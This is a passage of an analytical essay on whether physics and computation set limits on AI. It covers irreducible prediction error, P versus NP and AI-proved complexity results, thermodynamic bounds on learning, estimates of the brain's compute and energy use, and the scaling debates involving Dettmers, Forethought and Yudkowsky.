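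Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states cut GraphCast's error by 31 percent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent. Some of the original improvement therefore probably came from a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere, but much of it didn't carry over. They now write that their latest work "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation".

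Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain why GraphCast is a poor test of Lorenz's argument. AI weather models learn from coarse data, which lack the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest, so they learn the average effect of those motions but not the rapid growth of errors. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its small errors grew slowly. In the version with a one-hour time step, error growth was much closer to what Lorenz described, and the forecasts were useful for only two days. Coarse data make better forecasts, but a model trained on them can't establish how predictable the real atmosphere is.

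### Are human forecasters near the floor?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the idea of irreducible error to human skill. They compare AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than with a superintelligent species, partly because people already perform close to the best possible level at some important tasks. Chess has no random element, so computers could go far beyond human players. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on elections and wars, which depend partly on events nobody can foresee.

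The floor is real, but it is hard to tell how close people are to it. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

For an event with a 70 percent chance, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. Separating the two terms requires knowing *p*, and nobody can rerun an election to measure it. As with English, a better forecaster can show that earlier ones were above the floor, but we can't tell from a good score whether a forecaster has reached it.

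A reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or will soon falsify. The evidence on forecasting was less clear in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores that month, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model. Extending the trend linearly, the institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

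Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not pull meaningfully ahead, so catching up would not refute them, and it would fit their view if models then stopped improving. A clear and lasting lead would count against it. AI could gain such a lead by making better use of the same facts or by taking in more facts. Taking in more facts would lower the floor on error itself, as knowing the coin's colour did.

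Weather forecasting shows the risk of assuming that a ceiling is close. One estimate put the records needed to forecast from past data alone at about 10³⁰ years, on the assumption that forecasters would search for a past day almost identical to today. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

Elections provide far less data than the weather. With few past cases to learn from, both human forecasters and AI models may have errors well above the floor. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could then come true because data is scarce, even if human forecasters are far from the irreducible error.

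## Computational hardness and proposed bounds on intelligence

Some problems, unlike predicting a coin toss, contain all the information needed to solve them, but every known method can take far too long. If no faster method exists, this limits any AI system, however well designed.

### P and NP

Suppose you have to divide 100 wedding guests between two rooms, subject to a list of conditions such as "Ann is in room 1, or Ben is in room 2, or Carla is in room 2". You can quickly check whether a proposed plan meets every condition, but finding one that does may be much harder, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to divide the guests. A computer that tried 10¹⁷ plans a second would need up to 400,000 years, and each extra guest doubles the time.

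Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can quickly answer without being given a proof. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every plan takes 2^*n* steps, which grows much faster.

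Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", meaning a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Many problems in scheduling, packing and route planning are NP-complete too.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computing, wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had just raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent. He did so because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related conjecture about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt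 a proof of P ≠ NP itself "is not far".

His confidence had been 97 percent until October, when AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP that many researchers had relied on. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than that for every positive *c*.

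"Eventually" can refer to problems too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm that OpenAI had announced a day earlier. He calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

### A principle of physics?

P versus NP is a question about algorithms, so even if P ≠ NP, some physical process might solve NP-complete problems efficiently when no ordinary computer could. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson proposed that no such process exists, and that physicists might eventually treat this as a principle like the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals.

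He called it the NP Hardness Assumption. In its precise version, he conjectured that no physical procedure can decide in general, within 10⁸⁰ seconds and with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, whether a network of 10⁸ points contains 10⁷ that are all directly linked to one another.

Part of Aaronson's evidence is a series of proposed shortcuts that don't work. According to folklore, soap films can solve a problem at least as hard as any in NP. If you dip two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, the film is supposed to form the shortest network connecting the pegs. A 2004 paper used this to argue that P = NP. Aaronson bought plates, copper rods and liquid soap, and tested the claim with small numbers of pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more, it often failed to, and dipping the same pegs twice could produce two different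 networks. The film can settle into any arrangement that small changes would not shorten, just as a rock can rest in a crevice high on a mountain.

Another idea is to leave a computer running on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light and return for the answer. Little time passes on the ship. But each extra wedding guest doubles the computing time, so the ship's clock has to run half as fast, which takes about twice as much energy.

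Quantum computers also fail, because they can hold a combination of all 2^*n* candidate answers at once, but a measurement reveals only one. In 1994 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that a quantum computer searching *N* unsorted items for a marked one needs about √*N* steps. For 100 guests that is about 10¹⁵ steps instead of 10³⁰, but 200 guests would again take about 10³⁰.

The proof covers only searches that ignore the structure of the problem. Quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly because Peter Shor found a structure they could use, and nobody has proved that 3-SAT lacks such a structure. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports another result, which rules out very large quantum speedups for computing a yes-or-no property of a huge string of random bits.

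Aaronson also thought a new principle should help physicists assess new theories. His would rule out time travel into the past, certain changes to the equations of quantum mechanics, and storing a number with unlimited precision. Physicists have begun to use it this way. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats a theory as implausible if someone could use it to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

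But the principle has not yet added much to the known physical limits. Aaronson notes that time travel and the changes to quantum mechanics would also allow faster-than-light signals, which relativity already forbids, and the Bekenstein bound already limits how much information a region can hold.

The most serious difference from Carnot's bound is that a mathematician could refute the assumption without an experiment, by finding a practical algorithm for 3-SAT. Aaronson accepts this and suggests splitting the assumption into a mathematical claim, that P ≠ NP, and a physical claim, that no physical process greatly speeds up a search that ignores structure.

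Neither half implies his precise version, which is about one particular size of network. A fast method for 10⁸ points could exist even if P ≠ NP, and might not exist even if P = NP, since an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps still counts as fast.

A critic might also ask why the principle should be about NP-complete problems. If physicists had instead assumed that nothing can factor large numbers quickly, they would have ruled out quantum computers. Aaronson replies that solving NP-complete problems would be a far greater power, because it would let someone find the smallest circuit that generates a given set of data, such as stock prices or the works of Shakespeare. He thinks that finding a short description of data is close to understanding it. Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956 that a fast enough method would let machines replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. This shows how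 surprising such a power would be, but that is weaker than evidence that it is impossible. AI models now prove famous theorems without a fast general method for NP-complete problems, so some of what Gödel expected from such a method is possible without it.

### Hard problems with easy cases

In complexity theory, a problem counts as hard if its worst cases are hard, even if other cases are easy. For example, suppose 1,000 wedding guests must each be assigned to one of two rooms. The first condition puts Ann in room 1, and each of the others requires that if one guest is in room 1, the next guest on the list is too. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible plans, but anyone can find the right one by going down the list once.

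Practical problems often have helpful structure too, although it is usually harder to see. The Computational Complexity blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) says that good tools now exist for many practical cases of satisfiability (the family of problems that includes 3-SAT) and of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

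A delivery company would also be happy with a route 1 percent longer than the best one. For some problems, though, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. One is splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, reports that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. This limit again applies to the worst networks, and an algorithm may do much better on the ones people care about.

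Cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every case, because a cipher is useless if an attacker can break it for most keys. Even if P ≠ NP, secure ciphers might not exist.

### A trivial bound that an algorithm reached

For easier problems, researchers can sometimes find both a lower bound on the computation required and an algorithm that matches it. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each of *m* possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called the minimum spanning tree.

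Any algorithm that works by comparing costs must compare almost every link with another. If it skipped a link that has an alternative route around it, its output would be the same whether that link was the cheapest of all, and belonged in the tree, or the most expensive, and did not. Each comparison covers two links, so the algorithm needs at least about *m*/2 comparisons.

The best earlier method that used no random choices took about *m* steps times a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network anyone could build. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes this factor, so the time is proportional to *m*. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked and then simplified the proof. The problem had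 been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

The practical gain is small because the old factor was small. The first explicit version of the new bound was 944*m* comparisons, which is worse than the old method on any real network. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, soon reduced this to 5.824*m* and proved that some networks require more than 1.641*m*. So no comparison-based algorithm, whether designed by a person or an AI model, can improve on the worst-case guarantee of 5.824*m* by more than a factor of about 3.5.

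Other trivial bounds turn out to be unreachable, though the bounds alone don't show this. Two *n* × *n* matrices contain 2*n*² numbers, so multiplying them takes at least about *n*² steps. The school method takes about *n*³. Many researchers were confident that better methods could get arbitrarily close to *n*², but Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means 10⁹ steps, ten times the trivial bound.

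### The heat cost of learning a rule

These bounds are expressed in computational steps. Physicists have looked for a bound closer to Carnot's by asking how much heat a system must release to learn.

Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, studied a single artificial neuron, the "student". It multiplies each input, either +1 or −1, by an adjustable weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" neuron with fixed weights provides the correct outputs. The student uses examples to adjust its weights so that it can also give the correct output for new inputs.

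The quantity they bound is the mutual information *I* between the student's answer and the teacher's on a new input. It is zero if the student is guessing and ln 2, or one bit, if the student is always right. They showed that

*I* ≤ Δ*S* + Δ*Q*,

where Δ*S* is the change in the entropy of one weight, in units of *k*, and Δ*Q* is the heat that this weight releases, in units of *kT*. The inequality comes from the second law. A weight that has learned something is correlated with the teacher, which lowers the combined entropy of the two, so the entropy of the weight by itself or of its surroundings has to rise to make up for it.

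A student that gets 10 percent of answers wrong has an *I* of 0.37. If the entropy of its weights hasn't changed, each weight must have released at least 0.37 *kT* of heat, or 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

A neuron with one weight can come arbitrarily close to the bound if the force pushing the weight towards the right answer builds up very slowly and becomes very strong. With many weights, successive examples push each weight in conflicting directions, so the weights never settle and keep releasing heat after the neuron has stopped improving. This makes the bound almost useless. Goldt and Seifert therefore derived a second bound that excludes the heat needed to maintain a steady state. By that measure, the three learning algorithms they tested were at most about 20 percent efficient in large networks.

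*Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derived a tighter limit for systems that learn continuously and checked it in models of quantum dots and of a living cell that senses a chemical. Like Carnot's engine, the model cell was most efficient in the slow limit, when the chemical's concentration rarely changed, but it then learned almost nothing per second.

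Goldt and Seifert assume that the weights are physical quantities at a single temperature, and that thermal noise moves them at random, as it moves beads in water. They also assume that one neuron can represent the rule. In a digital chip, a weight is a stored number that thermal noise hardly ever changes, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

Even if it did, it would set a very low minimum. A trillion weights would release about three billionths of a joule at *kT* ln 2 each. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule uses about 10¹⁴ joules, over 22 orders of magnitude more.

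### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of efficiency, one for learning and one for control.

The first is the number of bits an AI system learns about its environment per joule. Let *Z* stand for the unknown facts about the environment, such as the layout of a maze, and let *W* be the contents of the system's memory. The system's gain, which they call acquired "epiplexity", is the new information about *Z* that *W* contains after an episode of learning. The system can't learn more about the maze than its observations reveal, and Takahashi and Hayashi use a version of Goldt and Seifert's result to limit how much it can take in from those observations. If the entropy of its memory is the same before and after, the gain is at most

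*Q*/(*kT* ln 2) bits,

where *Q* is the heat released. At room temperature this is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, the inverse of the Landauer limit.

A system that starts with blank memory can, like Maxwell's demon, copy *n* bits into it reversibly, and so learn them while releasing almost no heat. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore count the energy needed to prepare the memory, and apply their limit to systems that repeatedly reuse the same memory.

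The second measure is a system's "empowerment" divided by the energy it uses, in bits per joule. Empowerment is the Shannon capacity of the channel from the system's actions to what it later observes. A system that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of three bits. Takahashi and Hayashi consider it plausible that roughly the same limit applies to this measure, but they prove it only for learning.

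They illustrate learning efficiency with two versions of the language model Pythia, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger one needs 0.45 fewer bits per token to compress test text, or 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy.

This figure depends on the arbitrary choice of a billion tokens. With a trillion, it would have been 100 bits per joule for the same two models. A model's storage capacity gives a firmer comparison. If the larger model's billion parameters take up 16 bits each, it can't have learned more than 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. Its training used about 7.3 × 10⁹ joules, so it learned at most about two bits per joule, 20 orders of magnitude below the limit.

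Takahashi and Hayashi attribute today's diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering, since current systems are nowhere near the thermodynamic limit.

### The missing unit

Takahashi and Hayashi say that their measures are not a universal intelligence score. A bit of epiplexity can be a vital fact or a trivial one. Similarly, someone who can switch eight lamps on or off has eight bits of empowerment, while an engineer who can only open or close a dam has one, even though the dam matters more.

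Carnot's proof depended on using the work from one engine to drive another. Bits are similarly interchangeable, because engineers can turn speech, pictures or text into bits and send them all down the same line. Nobody knows a fixed rate for exchanging skill at chess for skill at diagnosing illness, so this kind of proof has no obvious counterpart for intelligence.

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence on a single scale, by the average reward a system earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The scale has a maximum, but no computer can calculate a system's exact score, and the weights depend on the programming language used to judge simplicity. The definition also leaves out energy and computing time, so it can't connect intelligence to a physical limit.

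One reply is that bounds on the components of a task may be enough. Engineers have no unit for how good a vehicle is, but they know no vehicle can travel faster than light. Similarly, if a task needs some minimum amount of a resource, a limit on that resource also limits the task.

For example, some ciphers use a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If an attacker had to try them all and erased at least one bit each time, the Landauer limit implies that the search would take at least about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, as much energy as nearly three trillion Suns emit in their lifetimes. A reversible computer could avoid the erasures but would still have to carry out the search. The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Limits on prediction error and on arithmetic per joule can similarly apply regardless of intelligence to tasks that depend on prediction or arithmetic.

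This approach requires a lower bound on the computation the task needs, and such bounds are rare. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher of this kind lacks a shortcut, and researchers have no useful estimate of the minimum computation for tasks like writing software or designing a drug. There may also be other ways to do a task, as when an attacker who can't search 10⁷⁷ keys tries to trick someone into revealing the right one.

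## Arguments from physical limits to how far AI can go

Because intelligence has no unit, people who argue about how far AI can go usually compare it with the human brain. They estimate how much computing a brain does and how much energy it uses, then ask whether chips could match it. Some conclude that progress can continue for another year or two, others that there is room for more than thirty orders of magnitude of further progress.

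Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: whether a limit exists, how far off it is, and what will stop progress first. Hardly anyone disputes that a limit exists. Even Forethought, which thinks progress can go very much further, calls infinite progress implausible. The second and third questions need different evidence, because we can't infer from a physical limit whether money or electricity will run out sooner.

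### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI models efficiently, estimated in a blog post that it takes at least 10²¹ FLOP per second to do what a human brain does. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (connections) on each, the number of branches that carry signals into each neuron, and several factors for timing. He concluded that a technological singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) was unlikely this century.

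Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches, as Dettmers had done. Most synapses are not on any given branch, so a computer doesn't need to combine every synapse with every branch. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 50 branches, combining them all would take 500,000 steps, while processing each synapse once and then each branch once takes 10,050. Dettmers had also allowed 25 calculations per pair to cover recent history, which Byrnes would replace with a running record of the neuron's state. Byrnes arrived at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's figure, but warned readers not to treat this as his own estimate of the brain.

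The Landauer limit is another reason to doubt the higher figure of 10²¹ operations per second. A brain runs on roughly 12 watts, which would leave 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each operation, enough to erase only four bits at body temperature. Forethought allows ten erasures for a single 8-bit operation, so neurons would have to be more efficient than its limit for ordinary computing. The figure more likely describes the computation needed to simulate a brain in great detail.

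Dettmers's argument also gives the wrong kind of bound. If a detailed simulation would match a person, the computing it needs is an upper bound on what human-level performance requires. To show that AI can't reach that level, Dettmers needed a lower bound, which means showing that no other program could reach it with less computing than the simulation.

Hardware has since reached Dettmers's figure. About 57,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips can together perform 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second at peak speed, and AI developers now build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. These operations are less precise than the ones he probably had in mind, and no cluster sustains its peak speed.

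The estimate still matters for what AI could do at scale. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes concedes that if controlling each robot in real time took 10,000 high-end GPUs, one of his scenarios "basically falls apart".

### An energy limit on superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, make a similar argument in watts. They calculate the power that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would need:

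*E* = *E*brain × *f* × *G* × *s*.

Here *E*brain is 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. *G* is the number of people whose combined performance the AI has to exceed. Stiefel and Coggan set it at 8 million, assuming that 1 percent of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating for the rest. The margin of superiority is *s*, which they set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

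The estimate is that the AI would need 7.8 × 10²² watts, some 65 billion times the generating capacity of the United States. Even in the most favourable case, where the AI has to outperform only one person and is a thousand times more efficient than a detailed simulation, it would need about 10¹³ watts, or eight times US capacity.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*. Stiefel and Coggan start from a Swiss simulation of 10 million mouse neurons that used 270 kilowatts. They scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, then adjust for speed because the computer took more than eight hours to simulate one second.

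Their arithmetic contains two errors. Eight hours is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, but they use a factor of 3 × 10⁵. They also put the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts at 9 × 10⁸, when it is 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting both makes *f* about 40 times smaller and lowers the favourable case to roughly 230 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. That would be enormously expensive, but not "obviously unrealistically high", as they call their original result.

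A bigger problem is the premise behind *f*, that matching a person takes as much computation as simulating the person's brain in detail. This explicitly excludes shortcuts through clever programming, but computers already use such shortcuts. A person's brain uses about 3,600 joules in the five minutes it might take to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand. Simulating those five minutes would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ joules, even with the corrected figures. A processor can do the multiplication for roughly a billionth of a joule.

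Stiefel and Coggan reply that success in a narrow domain isn't equivalent to human intelligence. That is a fair point about multiplication, but they still have no evidence that broader abilities lack shortcuts. They also accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, perhaps in machines built from organic molecules. So even by their own account, they have described only a limit on semiconductor chip design.

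### Predictions with dates

Dettmers has made predictions specific enough to check. In about 2020, posting as tim_dettmers on the LessWrong forum, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only a limited amount of heat per square centimetre, signals can't travel faster than light, and larger memories are slower. He expected the industry to hit all these limits "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic, plus one or two from models designed to run better across many chips.

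As a forecast of computation, this has held up fairly well so far. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest runs of 2026 probably took around 10²⁷. That is an increase of three and a half orders of magnitude, and Dettmers had allowed for three or four.

But he also wrote that models "will not improve much further", which was badly wrong. GPT-3's time horizon on METR's measure was under a minute, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. He went wrong in reasoning from computation to capability, because nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computation will produce.

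He had set a strict standard for AGI, which required that a system not make silly mistakes a competent person would avoid. He said that with a looser standard he would roughly agree with a more optimistic forecaster. He saw only one way to meet the strict standard, a breakthrough in quantum computing around 2035 to 2037.

Dettmers (2026) writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that he switched from efficiency research to AI agents in August 2024, partly because efficiency research was running into diminishing returns. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, extends that judgement to the whole field of AI.

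The essay's main argument is that shrinking transistors improves arithmetic more than it improves fetching numbers from memory, so extra arithmetic circuits end up waiting for data. Dettmers thinks GPU performance for the price peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have made one-time improvements, such as faster memory and the step from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Models need exponentially more computation to keep improving steadily. Better GPUs used to supply much of that computation, but developers now have to buy it. He concluded that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

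Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the AI company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models often use less than 10 percent when answering users. He also called models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained the current ones on older chips.

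Using all of that capacity would make training at most five times faster. The computation used in the largest runs was growing 4.2-fold a year while this debate was taking shape, so a fivefold gain equals a little over one year of growth. The gain could be larger when models are answering users. Idle circuits support both Fu's argument and Dettmers's. Fu treats them as room for improvement, while Dettmers calls arithmetic that memory can't keep supplied with data "useless FLOPS".

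Which of them is right depends on how much software improvements can reduce data movement. Fu has some evidence from his own work. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), on which the two debated, lists him as a contributor to FlashAttention. This method reorders one of the main calculations in a language model so that the chip accesses memory less often. With FlashAttention, an older model trained up to three times faster on the same hardware with the same results.

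A year after the essay, some of its claims look wrong and others are still open. Dettmers wrote that we had essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements. Nvidia's Rubin performs about four times as many 8-bit operations per second as the previous generation and about twice as many per joule, and it reads its memory nearly three times as fast. None of these gains comes from switching to less precise numbers. But his claim was about performance for the price, and these figures don't include price.

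He had also suggested that Google's Gemini might be a sign of a plateau in AI progress. Time horizons have since grown about tenfold in a year. Better training methods could explain more of this growth than larger runs do. He had raised that possibility himself when he warned that research might make big clusters a liability.

His deadline for scaling is December 2027. Training runs would start to lose efficiency to data movement at about the same time, in 2028, if they kept growing at their earlier pace.

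Even if scaling continues, Dettmers could defend the claim in his title, because he now counts physical work as part of AGI and expects robots to remain too limited or too expensive for most of it. He does consider AI useful, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text.

### Room for thirty orders of magnitude

Forethought reached a very different conclusion in March 2025 by asking how far effective compute could grow without human constraints.

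| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | about 6 | The Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | Solar energy available on Earth |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | The Sun's total output |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It adds a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power on Earth. If the baseline is all the energy people now use, that increase would require capturing more than half of the sunlight that reaches the planet's surface, including the oceans. This is a ceiling rather than a forecast.

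The software estimate is the largest of those that apply on Earth, and the least certain. It has four steps:

1. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for some 30 years.
2. GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if the jump from GPT-4 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 got as much out of each operation as a brain does, people would be five orders of magnitude more efficient at learning, so software could improve by at least that much.
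4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searches blindly.

The sum is 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of a million.

The first step depends on the same disputed number as Dettmers's argument, the brain's operations per second. If the brain performed 10²¹, a lifetime of learning would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. GPT-6 would then already learn more efficiently than a person, and the five orders of magnitude would disappear. If the brain performed 2 × 10¹⁶, as Byrnes roughly calculated, a little under four orders of magnitude would remain.

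The second step is also out of date. OpenAI has released models called GPT-6, but if the largest training runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap in step 3 is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total would be 7 to 13. A newborn's brain also has structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and software would need some equivalent before it could learn as efficiently.

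The fourth step is mostly judgement, because nobody has a method for calculating how much better than the brain a learning algorithm could be. Forethought presents the exercise as a rough research note and says progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

### Is the brain close to its own limit?

In *How smart could a superintelligence get*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physics. One of their arguments is that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one firing took a thousand switches in a row, they say, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

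This argument is about what physics allows and is not offered as a prediction. Present AI systems are slower than physics allows because they spend so much time moving data. With the layer count and delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for training, a model produces at most about 550 tokens a second, around 170 times as fast as a person speaks. This supports the claim that machines can think faster than people, but it is far below 10,000 times as fast.

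Energy is more contentious. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the brain's energy efficiency about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, a writer on LessWrong, explains that if this figure is right, chips could keep improving by a factor of a million after matching the brain's efficiency. That would normally take perhaps two decades, but AI that designs chips might do it much faster. If the brain is near the practical limit, chips will have little room left to improve once they match it, and AI's takeoff will be slower.

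A 12-watt brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, about four million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is similar to Yudkowsky's figure. Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply that sides with Yudkowsky on this point, quotes Cannell's argument that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch. Cannell adds that most of the energy goes into carrying signals.

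Other critics answered that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so the energy lost in wiring reflects how brains and chips are built. Cannell had limited his claim to conventional computers, not reversible ones. The two sides are therefore largely describing different limits. Yudkowsky's limit comes from physical law, while Cannell's applies to machines designed to move charge along wires without recovering the energy.

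Cannell's argument is probably more relevant for the next few decades of hardware. On the same estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The estimated ceiling for CMOS chips is about 14 times higher for 8-bit numbers and nearly 60 times higher for 4-bit ones. This would let chips exceed the brain's efficiency by one or two orders of magnitude, rather than six.

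But an AI system doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to outperform one. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 80 million brains. Cannell's argument also covers only the brain's hardware, not the quality of its algorithms, and Forethought sees the most room for improvement in algorithms.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has already hit a physical boundary. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut couldn't absorb enough energy if both were larger. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* traces similar limits to neurons, which communicate through noisy chemical signals. If these accounts are right, they explain why people aren't much cleverer. Neither limit applies to computers, which run on an external power supply and don't use chemical signals.

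### What AI shares with engines and channels

These arguments compare AI with engines, channels and brains. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) argues that an analogy supports a conclusion only when a particular fact, true of both cases, justifies it, and that people can investigate this fact directly. He rejects the traditional rule that things alike in some ways are probably alike in others. That rule led people to expect water on the Moon, because its dark areas look like seas, and an ether to carry light.

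Norton's first example is Galileo, who saw bright points on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops, some as high as four miles. Galileo compared them to mountains on Earth at dawn. According to Norton, Galileo could just as well have mentioned a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The inference depends on light travelling in straight lines and solid objects casting shadows.

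Norton applies the same test to Lazare and Sadi Carnot. Lazare's machines and Sadi's engines both lose something irrecoverably when out of balance. The comparison still holds if friction replaces Lazare's colliding bodies. If drag is proportional to speed, the energy lost over a given distance is also proportional to speed, so the slowest motion is again the most efficient.

Computer chips, like engines, obey the second law of thermodynamics, so erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. The law sets no such minimum for steps that erase nothing, and it gives no reason to expect a limit on intelligence like Carnot's limit on engine efficiency.

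Language models and noisy channels are both subject to randomness that they cannot remove. Entropy therefore sets a lower bound on a model's prediction error, but this bound does not apply to how useful the model's answers are.

The brain is a physical object, so the laws of physics allow whatever it does on 12 watts. This is the sound part of Forethought's reasoning, even if the numbers are shaky. But the brain doesn't set an upper limit for machines, because they don't share its constraints, such as food and childbirth.

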